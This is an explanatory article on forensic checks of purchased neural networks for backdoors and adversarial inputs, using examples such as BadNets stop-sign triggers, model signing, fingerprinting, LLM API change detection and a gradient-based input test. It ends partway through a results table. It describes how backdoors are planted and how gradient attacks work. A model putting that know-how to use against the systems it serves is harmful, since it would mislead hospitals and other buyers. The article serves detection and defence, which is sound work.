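# Checking a downloaded neural network for attack with only a few reference samples

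## What an outside examiner is asked and has to work with

Organisations often buy or download neural networks that others have trained, and they can seldom see the training data. For example, a hospital might buy an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, to pick out suspicious chest scans. The vendor trained it on scans of other hospitals' patients and may not share them. Before its radiologists rely on the classifier, the hospital wants to know whether anyone has attacked it, so it hires an outside examiner. The examiner gets the model and a *reference set* of a few dozen clean, correctly labelled scans, either from the training data or of the same kind.

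Many hospitals could ask for such a check. By 5 December 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared 1,059 AI devices for radiology, according to an MIT team's count reported in AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. What an attack on one of them would look like is still informed guesswork. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical insider who adds about 250 doctored images to a training set of a million. The finished model misses early lung cancers in certain demographic groups, the errors resemble disparities that doctors already know about, and nobody finds the cause for years. The scenario is a projection from published security research, with no documented incident behind it.

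The hospital's question can mean two things. Someone may have altered the scans before they reached an unaltered model, so that the model misclassifies them. Or someone may have altered the model itself, so that it misbehaves on scans the attacker chooses. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, makes much the same distinction. An attacker at the deployment stage alters the inputs to a trained model, while an attacker at the training stage alters the training data, its labels, the model's parameters or the code. The examiner needs different tests for the two, and the difference is easier to see with a traffic sign than with a chest scan.

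### A stop sign, attacked in two ways

Suppose a classifier sorts pictures of traffic signs into three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. For each picture it computes one raw score per class, called a *logit*. A clear photograph of a stop sign might get logits of 5 for stop, 2 for speed limit and 1 for warning. A standard formula, the softmax, turns logits z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

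Here that gives about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest value. The scores depend on the picture and on the model's *parameters* (or weights), often millions of numbers that training has adjusted until the answers are right.

The *gradient* of a logit is a list of slopes, one for each pixel value in the picture. Each slope measures how fast the logit, such as the one for "stop", would rise or fall if that value increased slightly. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so its gradient has 150,528 slopes. Anyone who has the model's parameters can compute the slopes exactly, but someone who can only send pictures to the model and see its answers has to estimate them by trial and error or do without them.

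An attacker can also use gradients to compute a faint pattern that, when added to the photograph, lowers the stop logit until another class has a higher one. The result is an *adversarial example*, an input that someone has altered slightly, after training, so that a model misclassifies it. The attack does not change the parameters the vendor supplied. The *perturbation size*, written ε, is the largest change the attacker allows to any pixel. With ε = 8/255, no pixel value on the usual scale from 0 to 255 changes by more than eight steps, about 3 per cent of the range, which people will mostly not notice.

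The other attack starts before the buyer sees the model. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) took a collection of 8,612 US traffic-sign images, added copies of stop signs with a small sticker pasted on and the label changed to "speed limit", and trained a sign detector on the result. They trained separate models for three stickers, a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. The models classified 90.3, 94.2 and 93.7 per cent of the stickered stop signs, respectively, as speed limits. They also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the model classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

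Such a hidden behaviour is a *backdoor*, or Trojan. The sticker is its *trigger*, and "speed limit" is the *target class*, the output that a backdoored classifier gives when the trigger is present. The *attack success rate* is the share of inputs carrying the trigger that produce the attacker's chosen output. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) reports that most attacks aim for a rate above 95 per cent, which none of the three stickers quite reached. A trigger can also be a faint pattern blended into the whole picture, a colour filter, a slight warping or, in a language model, a phrase. Some backdoors are *source-specific*, so the sticker would work only on stop signs and not, for example, on a warning sign.

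An ordinary acceptance test would not have caught these models. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3, 87.1 and 90.2 per cent, against 90.0 for an honestly trained model. The bomb-sticker attack did lower accuracy on clean speed-limit signs from 88.3 to 76.3 per cent, but a buyer without an honestly trained version for comparison could not have detected the drop. Normal use will not reveal a well-chosen trigger either. According to *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, an attacker needs a trigger that is rare in the model's normal surroundings, or users would notice that something was wrong.

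The worry about a "model supply chain" also comes from *BadNets*. Gu and colleagues looked at the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular place to download trained networks, which hosted 39 models. One model's file did not match its published checksum, a short code that changes if the file changes. That model had 49 stars and 24 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch. Another 22 listings had no checksum at all. Retraining a downloaded model for a new task did not reliably remove a backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored US traffic-sign model on Swedish signs, it scored 74.9 per cent on clean pictures and 61.6 per cent on pictures with the trigger. For a model without the backdoor, retrained in the same way, the trigger lowered the score by only about two and a half points.

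### Evidence about inputs and evidence about models

Gu and colleagues point out that other researchers had already used stickers to mislead sign classifiers that had no backdoor. In that attack, the sticker's pattern has to exploit weaknesses the network already has, whereas someone who plants a backdoor can choose any sticker and train the network to respond to it. In both cases, an onlooker would see a car fail to stop at a stop sign with a sticker on it. Replacing the model would remove the backdoor but might do little against the other attack, because the new model would probably have weaknesses of its own.

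The literature has sometimes confused testing a model with testing its inputs. In *On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks*, Zhou and Patel (2022) called the hospital's situation "third-party forensics". They considered a network downloaded from the internet or bought from a company, with about 50 training samples for reference, and described the aim as finding out "whether a model is attacked". However, their method tests individual inputs for the trace of a particular family of adversarial attacks. Most later work on models from untrusted suppliers, including that of Popovic and colleagues, tests the model itself. In *Towards AI forensics*, Schneider and Breitinger (2023) explicitly choose to study systems that are "malicious by design" and leave adversarial inputs to others.

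The answer to one question is a poor guide to the other. If the examiner checks a month of the hospital's scans for adversarial alteration and finds none, the model could still have a backdoor that nobody has used yet. Even if someone had used it, there is no particular reason to expect Zhou and Patel's test to respond, because a trigger such as a Post-it note is not a pattern computed from gradients. If the examiner searches the model and finds no backdoor, attackers can still make adversarial examples for it, because these exploit flaws that honestly trained networks also have. Gu and colleagues call them bugs in non-malicious models.

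A backdoor does nothing until an input carries the trigger, which is why NIST describes backdoor attacks as needing control over both the training data and the data the model later receives. Some defenders therefore monitor a running system and filter out inputs that seem to contain a trigger. Catching such an input would also be evidence that the model has a backdoor. But the hospital wants to know this before it uses the model on its first patient. Popovic and colleagues also set such methods aside, because a developer of a safety-critical system cannot wait until an attacker has harmed a user.

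### How to score a test

Two percentages describe how well a test works. The *detection rate* is the share of attacked cases that raise an alarm, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of clean cases that do. Suppose an examiner tries a detector on six models. The three backdoored models get suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the three clean ones get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the detector catches two of the three backdoored models and wrongly flags one of the three clean ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches the third backdoored model but still flags the same clean one. Raising it to 0.65 removes the false alarm but still misses the backdoored model that scored 0.4.

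Researchers often report the *AUROC*, which does not depend on the choice of cut-off. It is the probability that a detector scores a random attacked case above a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pairing each backdoored model with each clean one among the six gives nine pairs. The backdoored model scores higher in eight of them (the exception is a backdoored model at 0.4 and a clean one at 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. The AUROC is good for comparing detectors but less useful to the hospital, which has one model with one score and still needs a cut-off.

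The meaning of a false-positive rate also depends on whether the test judges inputs or models. At a rate of 2 per cent, a test of inputs needlessly rejects two of every hundred clean scans, while a test of models would lead buyers to turn away two of every hundred sound products. "Clean" is harder to define for models than for pictures. A model can pick up a *natural backdoor*, a trigger-like weakness that arises from ordinary training without an attacker. A detector that flags one has found a real problem, and Popovic and colleagues would count it as a vulnerability whether or not anyone planted it.

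### What the examiner may hold

The tests an examiner can run depend first on access to the model. With *open-weights access*, the examiner can read the parameters and compute gradients. With *query-only access*, the examiner can only submit inputs and see outputs. A buyer may not get open-weights access, because the vendor may ship the model as a sealed program or an online service, as Popovic and colleagues assume. *ArcGen* (2025), a method for detecting backdoors across different network designs, uses only queries in order to respect the vendor's intellectual property.

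Query-only access also varies in how much the model's output reveals. Many methods rely on a probability for every class, but the external auditor in *STEP* (2026), which deals with backdoors in audio models, gets only the predicted label for each query. Schneider and Breitinger add a case between open weights and query-only access, in which the investigator has a compiled program without its source code but can observe its memory while it runs.

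Researchers tend to assume that the examiner has a few clean samples. *SoK* (2025), a review of how people evaluate backdoor defences, assumes a trusted set of them in every setting it describes, including those where the defender cannot see the training data. An examiner searching for a backdoor needs samples to put candidate triggers on. If the backdoor is source-specific and works only on stop signs, a reference set without stop signs will not reveal it, however many other signs it contains. An examiner with many samples has more tests to choose from, since most detectors of adversarial examples depend on detailed statistics of clean data or on training a second network.

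An examiner can work without any samples. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) describes a defender who queries only the network's "head", the last part, which turns internal features into logits. The defender needs no pictures or parameters, but must be able to feed numbers directly into the head, which a sealed online service would not normally allow.

Other models can stand in for missing data. A trusted original of the suspect model is the most valuable, because the examiner can compare the two. Without one, the examiner can train a collection of clean and deliberately backdoored models and check which group the suspect resembles. The defender in *ArcGen* does this knowing only the general kind of data the suspect model was trained on. Training these models takes computing power and skill, and Popovic and colleagues assume that their developer has neither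 to spare. Published statistics about the training data can sometimes help too. The method in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a few clean samples and counts of how often each kind of object occurred in the training data. Many publishers release these counts even when they withhold the images.

The table lists the main combinations. In it, *trigger inversion* means searching for an input change that makes a suspect model behave as if its trigger were present.

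| Access to the model | Reference material | What the examiner can test |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | A trusted original | The model, by comparing it with the original |
| Open weights | A few samples | Inputs, for traces of adversarial alteration (Zhou and Patel); the model, by trigger inversion with gradients |
| Open weights | Many samples | The same, plus inputs with detectors that need detailed statistics or a second network |
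| Query-only, with class probabilities | A few samples | The model, by trigger inversion through trial and error (Popovic and colleagues) |
| Query-only, with class probabilities | Clean and backdoored models that the examiner trains | The model, by its resemblance to either group (*ArcGen*) |
| Queries to the head of the network | None | The model, by probing the head (*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*) |

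The hospital's examiner, who has a few dozen scans, is in the second row if the vendor provides the weights and in the fourth if it does not. Having the weights matters most for the question about inputs, because Zhou and Patel's test needs gradients.

### Why the training data stays with the vendor

An examiner's work would be simpler if the vendor shared its training data, but vendors often refuse because a large, well-labelled collection is a trade secret that a competitor could use to build the same product. Often they are also not allowed to share it. Zhou and Patel give commercial face datasets and patients' CT scans as examples of data that owners have to keep private, and Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy laws, such as HIPAA in the US and the GDPR in Europe, can hinder the audits across institutions that would help expose a poisoning campaign. Even when the data is available,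 a buyer may lack the means to store and process it. In *federated learning*, where many hospitals train one model together without pooling their scans, nobody has the full dataset to share, even with a trusted examiner.

This rules out backdoor detectors that look for poisoned samples in the training set. Among thousands of pictures labelled "speed limit", a few dozen stop signs with yellow stickers should stand out, if not to the eye then in the way the network processes them. Popovic and colleagues list six such techniques and exclude them all because their developer never receives the training set. *SCR* (2026) is a recent method of this kind. It needs only a small set of clean reference samples, but it compares them with the complete training data and assumes that the defender also controls the training. That suits a company checking data it has collected from outside contributors, but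 not the hospital, which has no training data to check.

Even if the vendor shared its training data, an examiner could not rule out a backdoor by inspecting it. Detectors that inspect training data assume that the backdoor was introduced through that data. An attacker who edits the trained parameters or replaces the file on a download server leaves the training data unchanged.

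## Gathering reference material: a trusted copy and a few samples

If the examiner can get a trusted original of the hospital's classifier, the first check takes minutes and needs no scans. The examiner uses an algorithm such as SHA-256 to compute a *cryptographic hash*, a checksum that is practically impossible to forge, for the hospital's file and for the original. If the two hashes match, the files can be treated as identical.

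An attacker who controls a download page can replace both the file and the hash printed beside it. A *digital signature* prevents this because the publisher makes it with a private key that nobody else holds, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, has a standard format for signing models, described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). The publisher lists every file in the model's package with its hash, then signs the list. A buyer who verifies the signature knows that the model came from the expected publisher and that nobody has altered it since it was signed.

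Few buyers could do this until recently. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, noted that nothing on hubs such as Hugging Face and Kaggle indicated whether an uploaded model was the one its creators meant to train. They recommend signing a model during training and checking the signature at every later step, including when someone builds another model on top of it. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

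A mismatch is harder to interpret than a match. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), a paper on tracing the ancestry of language models, points out that any change to the weights changes the hash. The hash will differ whether the vendor rounded the parameters so the model could run on cheaper hardware or someone planted a backdoor. An examiner with both files can subtract one set of parameters from the other, but this does not explain the differences. *TamperNN* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compared a public face-recognition model with a backdoored version, and the altered weights did not show how far the accuracy had shifted. The simplest response to an unexplained mismatch is to install the trusted original.

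### Checking a remote copy by its answers

Hashing requires the file, so if the model sits in a sealed device or behind an online service, the examiner can instead send the same inputs to it and to the trusted original and compare the answers. Most inputs are useless for this, because a modified model gives the same answers as the original to nearly all of them. Le Merrer and Trédan looked for more useful inputs, which they called *markers*, and assumed that the device returns only a label.

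Suppose each marker has a probability p of changing its label when someone tampers with the model, and that the markers behave independently. The chance that at least one of s markers changes is

1 − (1 − p)ˢ

For a 99 per cent chance of detection, the examiner needs seven markers if p is 0.5 and 459 if p is 0.01, so finding inputs with a high p greatly reduces the number required. These inputs tend to lie close to a *decision boundary*, where two classes tie for the highest score, because a small change in the weights shifts the boundary and leaves some of them on the other side.

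Le Merrer and Trédan tried three ways of finding such inputs. The first nudged every weight of the original slightly at random and kept the test pictures whose labels changed. The second made adversarial examples with the smallest ε that still gave enough misclassified pictures, so that the examples lay just across a boundary. The third filled pictures with random black and white pixels without using the model, on the theory that training does little to determine the boundaries so far from any real picture.

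On small classifiers of handwritten digits, fewer than 2 per cent of ordinary test pictures changed label after modifications such as compression or a little retraining. The adversarial examples changed label most often on average, and in one case 86 per cent of them did. On a backdoored digit classifier, about 5 per cent of ordinary pictures and 45 per cent of random-pixel pictures changed label. By the formula, ten random-pixel pictures would expose that backdoored model 99.8 per cent of the time, and ten ordinary ones only about 42 per cent. The method missed some very slight changes. In one test, the tampering altered the model's accuracy by 0.02 points, and none of the 100 markers changed label.

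Also in 2019, He, Zhang and Lee, in *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, computed good test inputs directly. The gradients described earlier measure how an output responds to each pixel. He and colleagues used the slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights W, and defined the sensitivity of an input x as

S(x) = Σᵢ ‖∂fᵢ(W, x)/∂W‖²

where fᵢ is the model's i-th output. They started from an ordinary picture and adjusted its pixels to raise S, while keeping it close enough to the original to look natural. In practice they counted only the weights of the last layer.

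One such picture may not be enough, because some of the network's neurons output zero for it, and changing a weight attached to one of those neurons has no effect on the answer. He and colleagues therefore generated 500 candidates and repeatedly picked the one that activated the most neurons not yet covered. With only the top label available, one picture missed a backdoor 5.93 per cent of the time, two missed it 0.22 per cent of the time, and three missed it less than once in 10,000 trials. It took 38 ordinary pictures to bring the miss rate down to one in 10,000. Compression was harder to detect. One picture missed it almost half the time, but using eight reduced the miss rate to 0.04 per cent.

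Both methods assume that the test queries stay secret and that the model's answers are stable, and later work has weakened both assumptions. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, re-tested five such methods, including the one by He and colleagues, and found that they lose their advantage over ordinary inputs if a dishonest provider can recognise the test queries. The 2019 papers could guarantee no false alarms because an unmodified classifier always gives the same picture the same label. But large language models on shared hardware do not always give the same answer to the same prompt, even at temperature zero, where a model should always choose its most likely next word.

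*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) turns this instability into a test. The team sends very short prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer, which means that the model's two most likely words are almost equally probable. After even a slight change to the model, it usually gives the same word every time. The test had an AUROC of 0.9 on deliberately modified models and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks, while the best other method that used only the output cost $67 a year and reached 0.88. The team found usable prompts for 78 per cent of 131 commercial services. In a separate run, they monitored 53 services for 23 days and detected lasting changes in eight. One provider's public log confirmed that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

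Changes like this are common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), by four of the same researchers, reports 37 suspected changes across 189 services in a little over four months, 34 of them in open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. This kind of monitoring misses any substitution made before the first measurement. An examiner who can run a trusted copy locally can do better with the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which compares the remote model's answers with the local copy's and avoids queries that a provider could easily spot. Detection is still hard, and *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers who substitute another model for only some requests, or who behave well on known benchmarks.

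Even a perfect match shows only that the hospital's copy is faithful, not that the original was clean. If Gu and colleagues had signed their backdoored stop-sign detector, the signature would have verified, the hashes would have agreed and every marker would have returned the expected label. A comparison protects the hospital against someone who tampers with the network on its way from the vendor. If the hospital doubts the vendor or its training data, the examiner needs samples.

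### What the samples are for

The first use of a reference set is to check that the model does its ordinary job. This mostly catches the examiner's own mistakes, such as feeding in scans at the wrong brightness scale. It will not reveal a backdoor like those in the stop-sign models, especially with a small reference set, which gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. If a classifier gets 45 of 50 samples right, its true accuracy could plausibly be between 78 and 97 per cent.

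Clean samples also set the threshold for a test of inputs. If the examiner scores n clean samples and flags any input that scores higher than all of them, a new clean input of the same kind will trigger a false alarm with probability 1/(n + 1), or about 2 per cent for the 50 or so samples that Zhou and Patel assumed. That is an average over many possible reference sets. With an unlucky set of 50, the false-positive rate could be close to 6 per cent, and no set of that size can establish a rate of one in a thousand. If the reference scans come from a different make of scanner than the inputs, the threshold may be too high or too low. The false-positive rate for a test of models depends on how clean models score, so estimating it requires a set of clean models as well as pictures.

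The third use is to carry candidate triggers. A search procedure puts thousands of changing patterns on the samples until one works.

Finally, the examiner needs separate samples to confirm whatever the search finds, because the search adapts its pattern to the pictures it uses. Given a single picture, it can nearly always find an adversarial example, a small change that alters the label even in a clean model. A real trigger should also work on pictures the search didn't use.

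### How many samples confirmation needs

Suppose the search has produced a candidate trigger. The examiner fixes it, applies it to n fresh samples that do not belong to the target class, and it succeeds on all of them. Let q be the trigger's true attack success rate. If the samples are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is qⁿ. The one-sided 95 per cent lower bound is the value of q at which such a run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

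qⁿ = 0.05, so q = 0.05^(1/n)

| Successes out of n fresh samples | Lower bound on the attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% |
| 5 of 5 | 55% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 30 of 30 | 90% |
| 50 of 50 | 94% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |

Most attackers aim for a success rate above 95 per cent, so an examiner who wants to show that a candidate works that well can reasonably aim for 59 samples. Raising the bound from 95 to 99 per cent would take 299. A single failure in 50 samples lowers the bound from 94 to 91 per cent, and an examiner who expects one failure needs 93 samples to get back to 95. But ten successes out of ten already put the bound at about three in four, and no buyer would accept a classifier that a small sticker can fool that often.

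The calculation depends on conditions that are easy to break. The samples must be independent, and fifty scans of one patient are not. If the examiner tests ten candidate triggers and reports the best, the 5 per cent chance of error has to cover all ten, which lowers the bound for 50 out of 50 to about 90 per cent. The bound describes only how reliably the trigger works, so a natural backdoor, which no attacker planted, could pass the same test.

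Source-specific backdoors make the shortage of samples much worse. A classifier might recognise 43 kinds of traffic sign, with a reference set of one picture of each. If a trigger works on every class, the examiner can confirm it on the 42 pictures outside the target class, provided the search did not use them. Success on all 42 gives a bound of 93 per cent. If the trigger works only on stop signs, only one picture is relevant, because the trigger is meant to fail on the other 41. One success out of one gives a bound of 5 per cent. If the search has already used the stop-sign picture, the examiner has none left for confirmation.

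A detector that works with one sample per class can raise an alarm, for example because a stop sign is suspiciously easy to turn into a speed limit sign compared with other pairs of classes. The examiner can then collect 59 more pictures of stop signs, instead of collecting 59 pictures of each of the 43 classes in advance, which would require 2,537 pictures.

The most worrying backdoor for the hospital is one that makes the classifier pass a suspicious scan as normal. Only scans that really are suspicious can reveal it. If just eight of the examiner's 40 scans are suspicious, eight successes would give a bound of 69 per cent, even if none of the eight had been used in the search. An examiner who can choose should ask for more suspicious scans and fewer healthy ones.

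### Where the samples come from

Samples from the seller's own training set would be the closest match, but when that data is private, every other source is a compromise. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2023) give a rough idea of how much a poorer match can matter in *Finding Meaningful Distributions of ML Black-boxes under Forensic Investigation*. They copied a classifier of ten kinds of small photographs by training a new network on its answers to 5,000 pictures. The copy's accuracy was 81.3 per cent with pictures from the original collection, 45.5 per cent with pictures from Caltech101, a general collection containing many similar objects, and 34.4 per cent with pictures of flowers.

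Copying a model is a different task from searching it for a trigger, so these figures do not apply directly to the search. The results by class are more useful, because they show that a reference set can look suitable overall and still be nearly worthless for one class, which may be the class with the backdoor. The copy made with Caltech101 recognised 83.8 per cent of ships but 0.1 per cent of cars.

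A dishonest seller could leave out samples of the class on which the trigger works, or supply too few samples to confirm anything. As a safeguard, the examiner can ask the seller for a hash of every training file, then pick files at random. The seller then can't choose convenient samples or swap them later, though it could still have left the doctored files off the list. Even an honest seller may unknowingly pass on poisoned samples. A stop sign with a sticker and the label "speed limit" will pass an accuracy check because the model predicts that label, so a person should look at every sample. They will notice a Post-it note but not a faint pattern. Privacy rules may also stop the seller from releasing even 50 patients' scans.

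The hospital could avoid relying on the seller by asking its own patients to volunteer their scans and having its radiologists label them. These scans will come from different scanners and a different population than the training data, but they resemble the scans the model will be used on, which arguably matters more to the buyer. An attacker would have trouble slipping doctored scans into the hospital's own archive, but not into a collection gathered through an open appeal on the internet. The main weakness is the limited number of volunteers, since the hospital may have only a handful of patients with a rare disease to ask.

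Public collections are easier to get and often much larger, and someone else has usually dealt with consent. The seller cannot pick the samples, but it can guess which well-known collection an examiner will use and make sure the model behaves well on it. Contamination is also a risk that is easy to underestimate, because if the seller trained on the same public collection and someone had poisoned it, the examiner would download the same doctored pictures. Examiners can reduce this risk by using two unrelated collections, and by looking again at any picture that a person would call a stop sign and the model calls a speed limit before discarding it as a labelling error.

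The examiner can also make samples with an image generator, as Zhang and colleagues did. A generator can produce chest X-rays without involving a patient or a seller. Zhang and colleagues found most of their generated images good enough for their purpose, with occasional errors. Errors could matter a great deal for a medical classifier, since a radiologist would have to decide whether an invented shadow counts as a tumour.

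Another option is to reconstruct samples from the suspect model. Chen, Fu and colleagues argued in *DeepInspect* (2019) that a buyer will often have neither clean training data nor a trusted original. Their method starts from an arbitrary input x and adjusts it to minimise 1 − f(x; t), where f(x; t) is the probability the model assigns to class t. Repeating this for every class gives a substitute training set, which the method uses to look for triggers. It distinguished backdoored models from clean ones on all five benchmarks.

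Reconstructed samples cannot test the model's accuracy, because the model supplies both the picture and the label. A picture that the model classifies as a speed-limit sign with very high confidence might also contain the trigger. Reconstruction does not remove the privacy problem, since it can expose personal details if the model was trained on faces or scans. Some later detectors use noise instead of realistic pictures.

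### When nobody knows what the model expects

The hospital at least knows that its classifier takes chest scans. An investigator who finds an unlabelled model file on a seized computer may not know whether it sorts faces, X-rays or traffic signs, and so cannot gather samples. Zhang and colleagues developed a search method for this case. It needs only the model's labels and uses ImageNet, a public collection of pictures whose 1,000 categories form a tree.

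The search feeds the model pictures from each category, along with shifted, rotated and noisy versions, and records how consistently they land in the same output class. For the "airplane" class of a test model, the best scores were 0.94 for airliners, 0.92 for wings and 0.84 for warplanes, followed by 0.74 for hammerhead sharks. To exclude unrelated categories such as sharks, the search also measures how close the categories are in the ImageNet tree and favours a cluster of related ones. Finally, it keeps only the pictures that the model assigns to the target class. In the copying experiment, 5,000 pictures chosen this way gave an accuracy of 72.0 per cent, much higher than with Caltech101 and not far below the result with the original collection.

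Zhang and colleagues also tried the search on two undocumented models from Hugging Face. The first had 1,000 output classes, and 991 of them each matched a single ImageNet category. It classified ImageNet's training pictures with 99.5 per cent accuracy and its test pictures with 69.5 per cent, so it was almost certainly trained on ImageNet. The second had three classes, all of which matched plants. A collection of leaf pictures fitted even better. Its best match was a tree from the bean family, and the model's filename contained the word "beans".

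The method can only find what is in the collection. ImageNet has no X-rays, so the team experimented with generated ones. The search can also be misled on purpose. The team trained a classifier of handwritten digits on a few hundred extra photographs per class, pairing the digit 0 with aeroplanes. The classifier still recognised digits with 99.2 per cent accuracy, but the search identified the contents of its "0" class as wings, airliners, warplanes and airships. An examiner should therefore treat the result as a lead and check it against other information about the model.

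### What a seller could offer in place of its data

A seller that cannot release its data might instead offer evidence about how the training went. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) studies a client who rents computers from a cloud company to train a model and worries that the company will plant a backdoor. In the hospital's case, the client would be the vendor. The client divides the training into stretches of k steps. One company does all the training, and for m of the stretches the client has n − 1 other companies repeat the work from the same starting point.

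Honest companies will return slightly different models because training involves some randomness, but the models should behave similarly. A company that also trains a backdoor into its model should return one that behaves less like the others. To measure the distance between models, the method covers random parts of some reference pictures and records how each model's output changes. It uses these changes to calculate which parts of each picture affect each model's output, and compares the results. Comparing the weights directly is less reliable, since two models with similar weights can behave quite differently. The method then finds the tightest cluster of distances, assumes it is the honest group, and tests whether the main company belongs to it.

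In 15 runs with eight honest and eight malicious companies, the method classified 239 of 240 companies correctly (99.6 per cent). With its standard statistical test, it needed about six honest companies to keep accuracy above 95 per cent. Jia and colleagues also made it work with three companies, two of them honest, by giving each the same job five times. The method assumes that malicious companies do not cooperate. If they all planted the same backdoor and outnumbered the honest ones, they could form the tightest cluster.

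If training takes T steps and the attacker needs only one of them, the client has an m·k/T chance of repeating the stretch that contains it. The extra work is m·k·(n − 1) steps, plus comparing the models. One of the experiments had 45 stretches of 2,000 steps. With eight companies, repeating nine of the stretches would give a 20 per cent chance of catching a one-step attack and require extra computing equal to 1.4 times the original training. Repeating all of them would require seven times the original training. These are worst-case figures, because a backdoor tends to fade unless the attacker keeps reinforcing it.

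Under this scheme, the hospital would not need to see any patient data, but every company that repeats the work would. A vendor that is not allowed to share scans with one buyer probably can't send them to seven more cloud companies. The scheme also checks the companies rather than the vendor, so it is the wrong check for a buyer who distrusts the vendor. If the vendor's own data contains images of stop signs with stickers on them, labelled "speed limit", every honest company will learn the same backdoor and the results will agree. Someone the hospital trusts, perhaps an auditor bound to secrecy, would have to examine the data to rule that out.

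The vendor also has to plan for this before training, or at least keep the intermediate versions of the model. *Training Leaves Traces* raises the same objection to proof-of-learning, an older scheme in which the trainer keeps a detailed record for others to check, because models already on the market lack such records. Cryptography can in principle prove that a company carried out the agreed training, but Jia and colleagues consider that it takes far too much computation for deep learning at present. Their own distance measure works only for classifiers, so the vendor of a text-generating model would need a different one.

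## Testing whether inputs to the model were attacked

Suppose the hospital has kept the 10,000 scans that its classifier processed last month, and suspects that someone altered some of them before they reached it. If the vendor has provided the weights, the examiner can use the test by Zhou and Patel. The test needs no second neural network and leaves the classifier unchanged, but it detects only attacks that follow the model's gradients in many small steps.

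The simplest attack in the family is the Basic Iterative Method, or BIM. The attacker starts from a clean picture x with the correct label y and repeats one update many times:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L(x + δ, y)))

Here δ is the change made to the picture so far, and L is the model's error, which grows as the model gives label y a lower probability. Each update moves every pixel by a small step α in whichever direction increases the error, and "clip" limits each pixel's total change to at most ε. PGD, MIM and APGD refine this procedure. AutoAttack is a package of several attacks, of which APGD contributes the most.

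### Continuing the attack

One early explanation of adversarial examples is that neural networks, though not linear overall, behave almost linearly over short distances, so many tiny pixel changes add up to a large change in the output. Zhou and Patel conjectured that an attack moves a picture to a place where the network is more linear than it is around a clean picture. A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so if they are right, the gradients should change less from point to point around an attacked picture than around a clean one.

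To look for this, the examiner attacks the suspect picture again. An attack needs a label to push away from, and the examiner doesn't know the true one. But if someone has already attacked a stop sign, the model will often rank "stop" last of all the classes, because the attack kept pushing it down. The examiner therefore pushes away from whichever class comes last. For an attacked picture, this continues the first attack from where it stopped. For a clean picture, it starts a new one. The test then has six steps:

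1. Take six BIM steps of 2/255 from the suspect picture, moving no pixel by more than 8/255 in total. With the starting picture, this makes seven pictures.
2. For each of the seven, compute the gradient of every class's logit.
3. For each class, compare its seven gradients in pairs by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if two gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The results form a 7-by-7 matrix with ones on the diagonal.
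4. Keep the matrix with the highest average.
5. Fit the curve A·exp(−|i − j|/σ) to it, where i and j are the row and column numbers.
6. Pass A and σ to a *support vector machine*, a standard method for drawing a boundary between two groups of points.

The number σ measures how slowly the similarity fades as the pictures get further apart. The fitted similarity between neighbouring pictures is exp(−1/σ) times A, which is 0.61A if σ is 2 and 0.90A if σ is 10. Between the first and last pictures, which are six steps apart, it is 0.05A and 0.55A respectively. Attacked pictures tend to have a larger σ and a smaller A than clean ones. More steps would not necessarily help, because every picture looks linear if the examiner attacks it for long enough.

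Because each picture is reduced to two numbers, a small reference set is enough to fit a boundary between clean and attacked pictures. Zhou and Patel took 50 random training samples and made attacked copies with BIM at four perturbation sizes, 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. For each size, they trained one support vector machine on the 50 clean pictures and their 50 attacked copies. An examiner who does not know the attack's strength treats a picture as attacked if any of the four machines flags it. According to Zhou and Patel, ten clean and ten attacked pictures may be too few, and using more than about 200 in total adds little.

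### What the test detected

The experiments covered three networks. ResNet-18 classified all 10,000 test pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. ResNet-152, a much deeper network, and Swin Transformer, a newer design, classified pictures from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The experiments on these two networks used 512 test pictures because the calculation is slow. The table shows detection rates averaged over the attacks BIM, PGD, MIM, APGD and AutoAttack.

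| Network | ε = 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | Strength unknown | False-positive rate, strength unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.4% | 80.4% | 31.8% | 1.5% |
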